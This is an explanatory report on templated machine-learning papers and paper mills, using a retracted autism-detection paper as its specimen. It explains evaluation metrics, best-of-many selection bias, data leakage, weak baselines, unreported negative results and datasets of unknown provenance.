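# Templated machine-learning papers: how they spread, and how research agents and reviewers should check them

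## What a templated machine-learning paper is

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Applied machine learning applies existing methods to practical problems, such as diagnosing a disease from a scan or forecasting demand for electricity. Much of its literature follows one recipe. The authors take a dataset that someone else put online, train a handful of well-known models on it, combine or adjust the best of them, report a table of scores in which the new version does slightly better, and claim an improvement. A templated paper is one that follows this recipe, whether a person or a program wrote it.

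AI tools have made the recipe very quick to follow. *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* (Barnett and Spick, 2026) describes producing a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, with no person choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. That speed is useful to paper mills, which are businesses that sell finished manuscripts or places on their author lists. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) found a median asking price of 788 dollars for the first author's place in advertisements from seven paper mills.

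### One specimen and its parts

In April 2025 the journal *Scientific Reports* published a paper on detecting autism from colour images of children. The journal's editor has since retracted it. The paper is constructed like a typical templated machine-learning paper.

The authors ran six image-recognition networks on an existing set of images: DenseNet201, ResNet152, VGG16, VGG19, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. All six are standard designs that don't have to be trained from scratch. A network that has already learned to tell everyday objects apart needs only some further adjustment (fine-tuning) to sort a new kind of picture, which is called transfer learning. ResNet152, which has 152 layers and builds up its answer from small local patterns, was the most accurate single network, at 89%. The authors then combined it with a Vision Transformer, another standard design, which cuts an image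 into patches and relates every patch to the others, and accuracy rose to 91.33%. They wrote that tools like theirs could make early detection precise and standardised, and transform early therapy for autistic children around the world.

Anyone could swap one of these parts and keep the rest. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mass production of papers from open health data, gives the equivalent template for that field: "The association of [Predictor A] with [Outcome B] in [Population C]", followed by the name of an open dataset. In applied machine learning, the template would be "a hybrid of model A and model B detects condition C in public dataset D with accuracy E". Earlier studies had filled in much the same blanks. In one covered by *Application of artificial intelligence in modern healthcare*, Akter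 and colleagues trained standard networks to detect autism in 2,936 facial images from Kaggle, a site for public datasets, and got 90.67% accuracy from an improved MobileNet.

The same template also appears outside medicine. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 101 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Almost all used data that other people had collected. The typical study compared 5 learning algorithms on 10 datasets using 3 measures, which gives 150 results.

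### What the scores mean

A model that has memorised its examples can repeat the answers without having learned anything that applies to new cases. Researchers therefore train the model on one part of their data, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. A common split is 70% and 30%. Many set aside a third part for choosing the model's settings, so that the test set stays unused until the end. Because the score from a single split can be high or low by chance, others prefer cross-validation, in which they cut the data into perhaps ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Testing on unseen data is elementary, but Destefanis and colleagues found none in 24 of the 101 papers they examined, and could not tell in another 7.

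When the question is yes or no, every test case falls into one of four categories, and the confusion matrix is the table of the four counts. The counts below are invented, but they produce the specimen's score.

| | Model answers "autistic" | Model answers "not autistic" |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: autistic** | 140 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| **Label: not autistic** | 16 false positives (FP) | 134 true negatives (TN) |

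The usual measures are all fractions of these counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 274/300 = 91.33%.
- Sensitivity, or recall, the share of autistic children whom the model finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 140/150 = 93.3%.
- Specificity, the share of other children whom it correctly clears: TN / (TN + FP) = 134/150 = 89.3%.
- Precision, the share of its "autistic" answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP) = 140/156 = 89.7%.
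- F1, which merges precision and recall into one figure: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 280/306 = 0.92.

On a test set of this size, ResNet152's 89% would mean 267 right answers, and the hybrid's whole advance would come to seven images.

Accuracy also depends on who is in the test set. If 2 in every 100 children are autistic, a program that labels every child "not autistic" is 98% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. The model in the table has respectable rates, but if it screened 10,000 children from this population, it would find about 187 of the 200 who are autistic and raise about 1,045 false alarms, so only 15% of the children it flagged would be autistic. The table doesn't show this problem because half of its test set is autistic.

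The claim of clinical promise tends to fail at that gap. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined 32 performance measures and concluded that accuracy and F1 can rank a wrong model above the correct one at most of the thresholds doctors would use. They also argue that good statistical scores don't establish that a model can aid decisions, because a missed illness and a needless treatment do different amounts of harm. Their worked example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers had data on 5,909 patients, and a separate study then tested it on 894 women recruited years later. Clinicians who use the often recommended threshold of 10% accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour they treat that way, a ratio they have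 to justify on medical grounds. Testing on people from another place or period is called external validation. The recipe usually requires only internal validation, which splits one collection of images and gives much weaker evidence of how a model would perform in a clinic.

A score also needs a baseline, which is the existing or simple method that authors compare a new one with. In the specimen, the baseline was ResNet152 alone. The lowest baseline is guessing, and some measures make it easy to compare a model with guessing. AUC, for example, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 whatever the mix of cases. With accuracy or F1, the reader has to work out what guessing would score. Of the 97 bug-prediction papers that sorted cases into two classes, 58 used a measure that lets readers compare the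 model with guessing immediately.

### Preprint, peer review, retraction

Many authors post their manuscript online as a preprint before a journal accepts it. In peer review, a journal's editor sends the manuscript to other researchers, who advise whether to publish it. Peer review can miss a great deal. In November 2025 *Scientific Reports* published another autism paper, whose main figure was an AI-generated picture with a meaningless bicycle and labels such as "Factor Fexcectorn". The journal's editor-in-chief told the newsletter that ran *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* that two independent reviewers had supported acceptance after two rounds. The journal retracted the paper in December, and Research Square, the site that hosted the preprint, replaced the preprint with the notice *WITHDRAWN* (2025).

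A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, says in its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) that the unreliable content may come from honest error, naive mistakes or misconduct, and that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors. The authors' institutions are responsible for investigating misconduct, according to Social Science Space's *Let's return to retractions being corrective, not punitive* (2024). A retraction alone therefore doesn't show that a paper is fraudulent, because the editor may never have investigated fraud.

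In the specimen's case, the editor objected to the data. The images seemed to have been gathered from the internet, with no clinical history, no confirmation that any child had a diagnosis, and no documented consent or ethical oversight. This description fits a collection of face photographs over which the publisher, Springer Nature, has withdrawn dozens of papers. The editor also removed the article. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* explains that removal takes down the text but leaves the title, authors and notice visible. The authors disagree with the decision. Nothing in the notice concerns the networks, the 91.33%, a paper mill or AI writing.

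Other notices give less detail. The Transmitter's *Scrutinized autism prediction paper retracted over problems in peer review* reports that in 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted a machine-learning study that purported to predict autism diagnoses, after finding manipulation of peer review. The retraction does not establish whether the model worked. Hindawi's parent company, Wiley, told The Transmitter that it deliberately limits the detail in such notices.

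### Fabricated, wrong, redundant, AI-written

Complaints about templated papers often run together four faults, or supposed faults, that can occur separately.

Fabrication means reporting data or experiments that never existed. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how paper mills probably work at scale, by changing only the technical terms in premade sentences and sometimes by inventing data and reusing figures. None of this requires AI, and reports of paper mills go back to the 2010s. The conclusion drawn from an invented experiment may happen to be true, but the experiment is no evidence for it.

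Other authors do exactly what they describe and still get a result that does not hold. JMIR Publications' *Retraction* (2025) withdrew a deep-learning study that classified autism from common genetic variants, because of analytical errors and irreproducibility. Authors can make analytical errors in good faith. The specimen may be another such case. Its hybrid network may really have matched 91.33% of the labels, but nobody can establish whether the labels were right.

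A redundant paper repeats a finding that is already in print. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, searched papers based on NHANES, a large US health survey whose data anyone can download. They counted papers as redundant when they tested the same exposure against the same outcome in the same national population. One pairing, a diet-and-lifestyle score with chronic kidney disease, appeared six times in a year. All six papers may have the arithmetic right, but a reader learns little more from six analyses of one survey than from one. Maupin and colleagues allow for an innocent explanation, which they call epistemic trespassing, where researchers new to a field and using AI do not know that others have already done the work. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts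 and click-data science*, point out that mass-produced health papers often use real data and suitable statistics but still add false discoveries to the literature. When enough people test enough pairings, some will look related by chance.

Finally, knowing that AI helped write a paper settles little about its content. Nick Erickson, one of the people listed with the model used in the paper with the bicycle, had only glanced at the text, but he thought its description of the model was wrong and probably machine-written. He still thought the model was a reasonable choice for a dataset of 120 cases. If the author had done a careful study and used AI only to correct the English, the paper would have been AI-assisted but sound.

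The template itself is not a fault either, since much sound routine work uses it. Scancar and colleagues used it to find cancer papers that resemble paper-mill products. They took existing lists of papers, compared BERT, a standard language model, with five similar ones, tuned it, and reported an accuracy of 0.91, almost the same as the specimen's. Their paper differs from the specimen in what else it reports. Their positive examples were 2,202 papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products, so the origin of each of those labels is on record. They also tested the model on more than 6,000 papers not used in its training, with the suspect ones drawn from a separate source, and warned that some labels may be wrong. Most of the presumed genuine papers came from elite journals or Nordic institutions, so the model may partly have learned to recognise where a paper comes from. Readers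 can see this weakness because Scancar and colleagues described how they chose those papers.

### Intent and evidence

A reader deciding whether to believe a result will rarely find out why the paper was written. Spick and colleagues concede that from the outside they can hardly distinguish a coordinated paper mill from many individuals using language models separately. Richardson and colleagues note that mills are known to alter an article's text after advertising it, which makes the distinction harder. Scancar and colleagues call their flags a statistical screen, "not an attribution of misconduct". Destefanis and colleagues found two papers full of garbled synonyms, such as "novel insects" for "new bugs", and asked the authors, editors and publishers for retractions, without success.

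Looking for fraud would have caught few of the problems in that sample. Only those two papers showed signs of a paper mill, but 100 of the 101 had at least one of the nine issues on the auditors' list. The list is strict enough to count a missing link to the code or a paywall as an issue, so a paper with an issue may still have a correct result. The auditors could check every item without judging the authors' honesty.

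Intent matters, because a reader who knows that nobody ran the experiment has no reason to check its numbers, and a careful forger can produce numbers that pass every check. But readers seldom learn about fabrication in time for it to help. They can examine a paper's contents at once: where the data came from, how the authors split them, whether the scores are consistent with each other, and what the baseline was. Dorothy Bishop, a neuropsychologist at Oxford, downloaded the face photographs behind the withdrawn autism papers and saw how their collector had obtained them. That was enough for her to reject the dataset, whatever the intent of the people who had used it.

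## How the recipe yields a better score without a better method

An author can follow the recipe honestly, copy every number correctly and still report a gain even though the method is no better. The winning score may be the highest of several that differ only by chance. Information from the test set may have leaked into training. The baseline may have been weak, and the paper may omit comparisons that went badly.

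### The best of many tries

A test set is a sample, so an accuracy score is only an estimate. Suppose a model would be right on a share *a* of all the cases it could ever meet, and the test set holds *n* such cases, drawn at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is then

SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

For a true accuracy of 90% and 500 test cases, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points. On roughly one test set in three, the score will differ from 90% by more than that.

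Now let ten methods, all with a true accuracy of 90%, take the same test. Some will land above 90% and some below, and the authors will print the highest in bold. If the errors roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best of *k* equal methods will score on average

expected best = a + c(k) × SE × √(1 − ρ)

Here c(k) is the average maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the methods' errors. The value of c(k) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 × 1.34 = 2.1 points too high. The paper would report about 92.1% for a method that is only as good as its 90% baseline.

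Different methods' errors on the same test set are rarely independent. If the set happens to contain many blurred images, all ten methods score lower, but none gains an advantage. Only the part of the error specific to each method affects which one comes out ahead. If the correlation between the methods' errors is ρ, that part makes up 1 − ρ of the variance, so the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.1 points to 1.5. Authors lose this reduction when they copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper that used a different split, because the two methods were not tested on the same examples.

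Luck also raises the best score more when the test set is small. If errors are independent, the best of ten methods gains 4.6 points from luck on 100 cases, but only half a point on 10,000.

The tries can be spread across many papers. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) applies the same reasoning to public leaderboards, where each team may submit only once and in good faith. In its example, contestants predict 20 flips of a fair coin. One guesser has a 0.0002 chance of getting 18 or more right. Among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000, or about 18%, and that person would appear able to predict coin flips. The winner's expected score on new flips is still 50%. A popular public dataset works like this contest, but nobody counts how many people have tried it.

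The remedy is to choose the best candidate using a validation set, which many researchers set aside in addition to the training and test sets, and to score only that candidate on the test set. Lucky selection then inflates the validation score but not the test score. A templated paper often reports every candidate's test score and picks the highest, which turns the test set into a validation set. The specimen autism paper listed six networks before its hybrid. The typical bug-prediction study that Destefanis and colleagues examined has 150 results to choose from.

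*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), by Maier-Hein, Colliot, Varoquaux and colleagues, examines how often chance could explain a published win in medical imaging. It uses the reported scores and an estimate of how closely such models agree to calculate the probability that a claim of superiority is false. More than 80% of papers that introduced a method claimed that it outperformed others. The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers on classifying images and in 53% of those on segmentation, which means outlining organs or tumours. Most of the classification papers therefore lacked the evidence to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. This doesn't mean that most of the claims are wrong, since a claim with a 6% chance of being false counts towards those figures.

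Some test sets are far smaller than 500. For *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, Gensheimer (2026) picked a recent paper at random from a feed of new articles on radiomics, which uses measurements of scans to predict how a cancer will behave. The paper covered 80 lung tumours and reported an AUC of 0.86. Its test set held about 16 tumours, of which about six had failed to respond to treatment. AUC is calculated by comparing each tumour that failed to respond with each one that responded, and six against ten make only 60 pairs. Ranking one of the six wrongly against all ten would lower the AUC by 0.17. The study also gave the model at least 112 measurements per tumour, with only about 26 failures to learn from. Gensheimer, a radiation oncologist at Stanford who has worked on such papers, calls the study fairly typical and expects that a larger sample would pick out largely different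 measurements.

### Data leakage

Repeating a test enough times averages out luck but not data leakage, because everyone who makes the same mistake gets the same inflated score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a spurious link between the model's inputs and the answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data, and they divide it into eight types. The link is missing from the new cases that the claim is about, so the model does worse on them.

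| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Authors score the model on its own training cases | All 15 papers in one review of research on family relations |
| Joint preparation | Authors fill gaps or add cases before they split the data | Stroke prediction, explained below |
| Joint feature selection | Authors use all the data, test cases included, to choose which measurements to keep | 48 of 71 papers in a review of clinical epidemiology |
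| Duplicates | The same case sits in both sets | A toxicology study |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away | Use of blood-pressure drugs as a sign of high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The model trains on data from after the events it has to predict | 3 of 9 papers in a review of IT operations |
| Dependent cases | Training and test cases come from the same people | Tissue images of one patient in both sets |
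| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population that the claim covers | An autism study without borderline cases |

Some of these are textbook errors, but recognizing others takes knowledge of the subject. For example, judging whether a drug is a fair input requires knowing when doctors prescribe it and what the model is for.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, drawing on 20 earlier reviews and critiques. The journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, lowered the number to 294. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields as of its May 2024 update. The total depends on how strictly one counts. For one review of 62 radiology papers, the preprint counted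 all 62 as affected, while the running list counts 16. The total also can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole, since the list contains only fields where someone looked for leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their survey as a lower bound because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code.

Leakage can create the gap between a new method's score and an old one's, because a flexible model can exploit leaked information better than a simple one. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where political scientists had come to believe that modern methods far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old technique that adds up weighted risk factors. Four papers in leading journals supported this belief, and all four had leaks. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two others reused the resulting dataset,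 and the fourth had used stand-ins for civil war as predictors of civil war. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They needed the papers' data and code to find these errors.

**Oversampling before the split.** This way of preparing training and test data together is common when the condition is rare. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are in the order that causes leakage.

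1. The authors start with 5,000 patient records, of which 250 (5%) belong to people who had a stroke. A model can reach 95% accuracy here by never predicting one.
2. To stop the model from ignoring strokes, they oversample. They copy each stroke record until there are 19 of it, which makes 4,750 stroke records against 4,750 others. Many authors instead generate synthetic patients who lie between two real and similar ones.
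3. They shuffle all 9,500 records and put 70% in the training set and 30% in the test set.
4. Each stroke record in the test set now has 18 twins, and the chance that none of them landed in the training set is 0.3^18, less than one in a billion.
5. The model recognises the twins, and the authors report its score as a score on unseen patients.

Oversampling before splitting can produce a high score even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the records contain only random numbers, and the model gives each test record the label of the most similar training record. Every stroke record in the test set has an exact copy in the training set, so the model "detects" 100% of strokes. It also labels 93% of the other records correctly, because non-stroke patients greatly outnumber the 250 distinct stroke patients in the training set. Overall accuracy is 96.5%. If the data are split first and only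 the training part is oversampled, the same model finds about 5% of strokes, as it would by labeling 5% of records as strokes at random. Synthetic patients make the leak less perfect than exact copies do, but it works the same way.

*Predicting stroke occurrence* (2025), an analyst's project on an open dataset of health records, identified more than nine published papers, some in prestigious journals, that had oversampled in the wrong order. Performance fell when the analyst used the right order. The project isn't a systematic survey, so it can't show how common the error is, but it does show that peer reviewers repeatedly let it through.

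In a second common leak, **the outcome is computed from the predictors**. This can happen even when the training and test data are properly separated. For example, doctors commonly diagnose chronic kidney disease when the kidneys' filtration rate stays below 60 millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size. They usually estimate that rate with a formula that uses the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. If researchers label patients with that formula and then give the model age, sex and creatinine, the model only has to learn the formula. It may score nearly 100% without giving a doctor any information that the laboratory report did not already contain.

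Van de Putte and Speeckaert (2026), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, reviewed 57 publications on machine learning for this disease and found several with such circular outcomes. The effect is visible in one study where models were trained on separate groups of measurements. The better model was 92.5% accurate with measurements that patients can take at home, while accuracy exceeded 99% with monitoring or laboratory measurements. Another team reported 100% accuracy on a public dataset of 400 patients but did not test on patients from anywhere else. Van de Putte and Speeckaert consider perfect scores biologically implausible for such a varied disease, and a warning sign of leakage or overfitting, where a model has memorised its data.

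They judged 49 of the 57 publications to be at high risk of bias, 7 at low risk and 1 unclear. A study could also be rated high-risk for using few patients, handling missing data badly or omitting an external test, so the rating alone doesn't show that a study had leakage. Creatinine is a legitimate input when a model uses today's value to forecast kidney failure in the next few years. One such model, tested on patients from two drug trials, reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.88, which are much more believable than a score of 100%.

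### Weak baselines

A gain is the difference between the new method's score and a baseline's, so authors can enlarge it by raising the first or lowering the second. They usually spend months on their own method and only an afternoon on the baseline. This can inflate the gain even if the new method's results contain no errors.

The most thorough study of this problem in one field is McGreivy and Hakim (2024), *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Engineers describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which relate changes in space to changes in time. Standard programs solve these equations approximately, usually on a grid, and a finer grid is more accurate but slower. Many researchers train neural networks to produce the answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article up to April 2023 that did this for fluid-related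 equations and compared the network's speed, or a proxy for it, with that of a standard program. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to outperform the standard program.

They tested each claim to beat a standard method against two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that equation. The first rule matters because researchers often generate training data with a standard program on a very fine grid, train a network that is less accurate than the program, and then compare the two on speed. The program itself can run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid, so the comparison can show a large speedup even when the network is no faster at equal accuracy.

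Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful, and 14 had a fair baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether an article broke a rule, they counted it as passing that rule, so borderline cases are unlikely to have inflated the count. They also noticed that articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains.

They then repeated the comparisons from ten articles, mostly highly cited ones, with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original one in nine articles, and it beat the neural network in seven. In one case, a thousandfold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. Another speed-up shrank to a factor of seven, which is still a real advantage. They didn't choose the ten articles at random, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the rate across the field, but the re-runs confirm that breaking the rules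 could change the conclusion.

Researchers in other fields have since found the same weakness, though not always to the same degree. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, studied programs that decide where to place material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. One network's published timings implied that it was 134 times faster than the classical program. Yang and Wang took that figure apart:

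- With both original programs on the same computer, the factor was 78.6.
- With an efficient version of the same classical algorithm, it was 18.6.
- When they timed the classical program only until its design was as good as the network's, it was 3.5.

Other ways of matching quality gave factors between 1.5 and 3.5. In these comparisons the matching point was found after the runs, which favors the classical program because a user would not know when to stop it. A second network was slower than the classical program on all six problems when the designs were equally stiff. Of six further methods, two kept their advantage over their own classical code, a third kept a much smaller advantage, a fourth lost its advantage, and the other two could not be compared fairly.

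Yang and Wang also had language models read 28 published speed claims. The models judged that 8 of them compared designs of unequal quality, while Yang and Wang counted 11. These figures are not comparable to the 79% for fluids, because the models passed claims when the text did not show whether the classical solver was efficient, as happened in 15 of the 28 cases.

An example from biology involves even simpler baselines. Several large networks, pretrained on data from millions of cells, were meant to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when scientists switch genes on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. For changes to two genes at once, their baseline just added up the known effects of changing each gene alone, and every network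 they tested on this task had a substantially larger error. For changes to genes that the models had not seen altered before, no network consistently beat the average of the training data. Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they used weak baselines. One was never designed for unseen genes, and another, a linear model, apparently predicted "no change" for each of them. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a later review, notes that newer comparisons have found measures on which the large models do better.

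These examples come from ambitious research, not from paper mills, and prestigious journals are no guarantee. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, took 36 prediction tasks from deep-learning papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. They asked an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to build a reasonable competitor for each in a script that could run for at most 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. They measured its strength as

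strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep learning − trivial)

where "trivial" is the score of a predictor that learns almost nothing, such as one that always gives the most common answer. If that predictor scores 50%, the published network 90% and the new baseline 88%, the strength is 38/40, or 95%. The median over the 36 tasks was 95.5%. In 12 of them, the baseline matched or beat the network.

The remaining 24 networks still beat the simple baselines, sometimes by a wide margin, and even a small lead over a good baseline can matter in practice. Some of the simple baselines were small neural networks. The AI model could often read the published score in the task's documentation, and Ellington and colleagues compared its results with that score without re-running the original network. Even with these caveats, a reviewer learns very little from a network scoring far above guessing until somebody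 has spent half an hour trying ordinary models.

In medicine, the obvious baseline is often an existing formula or a doctor's judgment, but few studies include one. Van de Putte and Speeckaert found only eight such comparisons, in seven of their 57 studies. Machine learning did better in five, equally well in one and worse in two. In one of the two where it did worse, 74.1% of an existing formula's estimates of kidney function were within 30% of the measured value, compared with 58.9% of the learned model's. Machine learning can therefore beat existing clinical tools, but we can't tell whether it did in the other 50 studies, because they lack this comparison.

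### The results that nobody reports

These errors would do less damage if researchers published their failures alongside their successes. McGreivy and Hakim examined a random sample of articles on solving equations with machine learning. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

A field could in principle be that successful, so McGreivy and Hakim looked for researchers who should have had negative results to report. Physics-informed neural networks are popular, but specialists know that they are much slower than standard programs at solving equations of this kind. McGreivy and Hakim sampled 60 articles that used the technique on fluids. Only 5 of them (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. Among the 76 articles that claimed their method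 was faster or needed less computation, 61 (80%) said so in the abstract. Some users of the slower technique may have cared about something other than speed, and McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence, not proof. But someone who read only the abstracts would rarely learn that the technique is slow.

Some of this selection happens before a manuscript exists, when authors choose which equations, datasets and measures to present. McGreivy and Hakim found articles that reported running times for some equations but not for others. Three articles compared their method with a strong baseline in the body but a weaker one in the abstract. Editors and reviewers then select again, favoring novelty and success. McGreivy and Hakim attribute this to good intentions as well as bad incentives, because people who want to find uses for machine learning are less interested in reporting where it has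 none.

Selection by teams and then by journals amplifies the luck from the first calculation. Suppose many teams each try ten methods that are no better than a 90% baseline, on 500 test cases and with independent errors. Their best scores will exceed the baseline by 2.1 points on average. If journals accept only gains of two points or more, about half of the teams get published, and the average published gain rises to about 2.7 points. The true gain is still zero, and no team has done anything its members would recognise as cheating. The two-point threshold also favours papers with leaks or weak baselines, because they are more likely to reach it than careful papers. A later author who cites the highest published score as the state of the art then has to beat an inflated number, which again favours papers with leaks.

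### When shared benchmarks work

Still, researchers have good reason to defend routine comparison on shared data. It lets them test an idea against everyone else's with little effort, and much of what now works in machine learning was tested through thousands of such comparisons. If small benchmark gains were mostly luck, the ranking of methods should change substantially on fresh data.

Researchers have competed for years on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. When other researchers built new test sets for both, accuracy fell by around 10%, but the order of the best methods stayed the same, Møllersen and Holsbø report. They pass on two explanations. With many possible classes, a model is less likely to fit the test set by accident, and competing models resemble each other, so chance affects their scores in largely similar ways. The original scores therefore overstated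 performance on new pictures but were still a good guide to which method to use.

Contests can protect a comparison further. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in a modelling competition, an impartial third party prepares the data and withholds the test answers until the end, whereas most scientists who use machine learning have access to the entire dataset while they build the model. Contests also report the results of the methods that lost. McGreivy and Hakim recommend more challenges like CASP, in which teams predict the shapes of proteins, a problem on which machine learning has made major advances. They want these challenges to set problems that scientists in the field want solved, that have verifiable answers, and that standard methods can't solve or can solve only with great effort. Authors who enter such a challenge can't choose a weak baseline for comparison.

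Even in a contest, the winner's score is the best of many and will tend to fall on new data. The choice of performance measure can also decide who wins. Møllersen and Holsbø report that switching between five measures completely rearranged the top of the leaderboard in a 2016 contest on recognising melanoma.

The defence therefore holds where the test answers are hidden, the test set is large enough to detect the gains being claimed, every method is compared with the same strong baseline, and the test resembles the intended use. A templated paper typically uses a benchmark's public data without these protections. Its authors make their own random split, can see all the answers, and choose which methods to compare against. Seven of the 20 reviews and critiques in Kapoor and Narayanan's original survey reported errors in work on standard datasets, often because nobody had specified a standard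 split or measure. Two papers can then report accuracies of 89% and 91% on the same named dataset even though they tested on different examples.

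## How datasets of unknown origin spread through papers

A result is unreliable if the patients in the dataset never existed, or if nobody knows what illness they had, even when the splits are careful and the baselines are strong. A dataset's provenance is the record of who collected it, when, where, how and from whom. People who write templated papers usually download their data, so they rely on a record that somebody else should have kept. Many of them look for data on Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Kaggle leaves the description of each dataset to the person who uploads it.

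### Two tables of patients

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking for data on clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing an illness. He found many datasets on Kaggle but no information about where they had come from, he says in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two large and popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes.

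The stroke table has 5,110 records and 12 columns: identification number, sex, age, high blood pressure, heart disease, marital status, type of work, place of residence, average blood sugar, body mass index, smoking, and whether the person has had a stroke. Gibson and colleagues checked the documentation of both tables against nine items about where data came from in TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Both scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026). Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

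Researchers in other areas do supply such details. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, applied TRIPOD+AI to 36 studies. Nearly all gave the data source, the dates and settings, the rules for including patients and the definition of the outcome.

A model's usefulness can depend on any one of these. For example, the stroke table shows that a person has had a stroke, but not whether the blood sugar reading came before or after it. Blood sugar often rises after a stroke, so a model could score well by detecting a consequence of the stroke it is supposed to predict. That would be temporal leakage, and nobody can rule it out without dates.

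The data in the tables also looked odd. Real clinical records have gaps, because staff skip tests and patients decline to answer. Retraction Watch reports that the two tables had very few missing values and thousands of duplicated patients between them. In the stroke table, body mass index is missing from only 201 of the 5,110 records.

Some duplicates arise by chance, and the number to expect depends on the size of the table. If *n* is the number of records and *p* is the probability that two different people agree in every column, then

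expected matching pairs = p × n(n − 1)/2

If two people have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching on every column, a dataset of 100,000 people will contain about five matching pairs by chance. The chance is far higher if the columns hold only whole years and yes-or-no answers, and many matches may then be coincidental. A reviewer therefore has to consider how finely the columns divide people before treating duplicates as suspicious. Duplicates can cause leakage between training and test data even when the patients are real.

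Neither oddity proves that somebody invented the patients, because whoever prepared the tables could have deleted incomplete records or copied rare cases. Gibson told Retraction Watch that basic checks would instantly show the data don't look real. In the journal, however, he and his colleagues conclude only that they could not verify the tables' authenticity and that nobody should use them for research or practice.

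A table with many missing values can also be synthetic. For *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, Uddin (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 50,000 records modelled on Kaggle's stroke table, and deliberately included some missing values so that users could practise handling them. Uddin labelled the records as synthetic, but if someone copied them without the label, the missing values would make the table look more like real clinical data.

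### From the tables to the clinic

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies with prediction models built on these tables. The first authors came from 32 countries.

Some authors named a source for the data even though the tables came without one. Retraction Watch reports that two papers attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, another to "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization, another to clinical volunteers, and another to electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey. These accounts contradict each other, so most must be wrong. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT who supervises Gibson and worked on the study, says most of these authors are "clearly lying", though some could have copied an origin from another paper without checking it. One team admitted that the data's provenance was missing but still made clinical recommendations.

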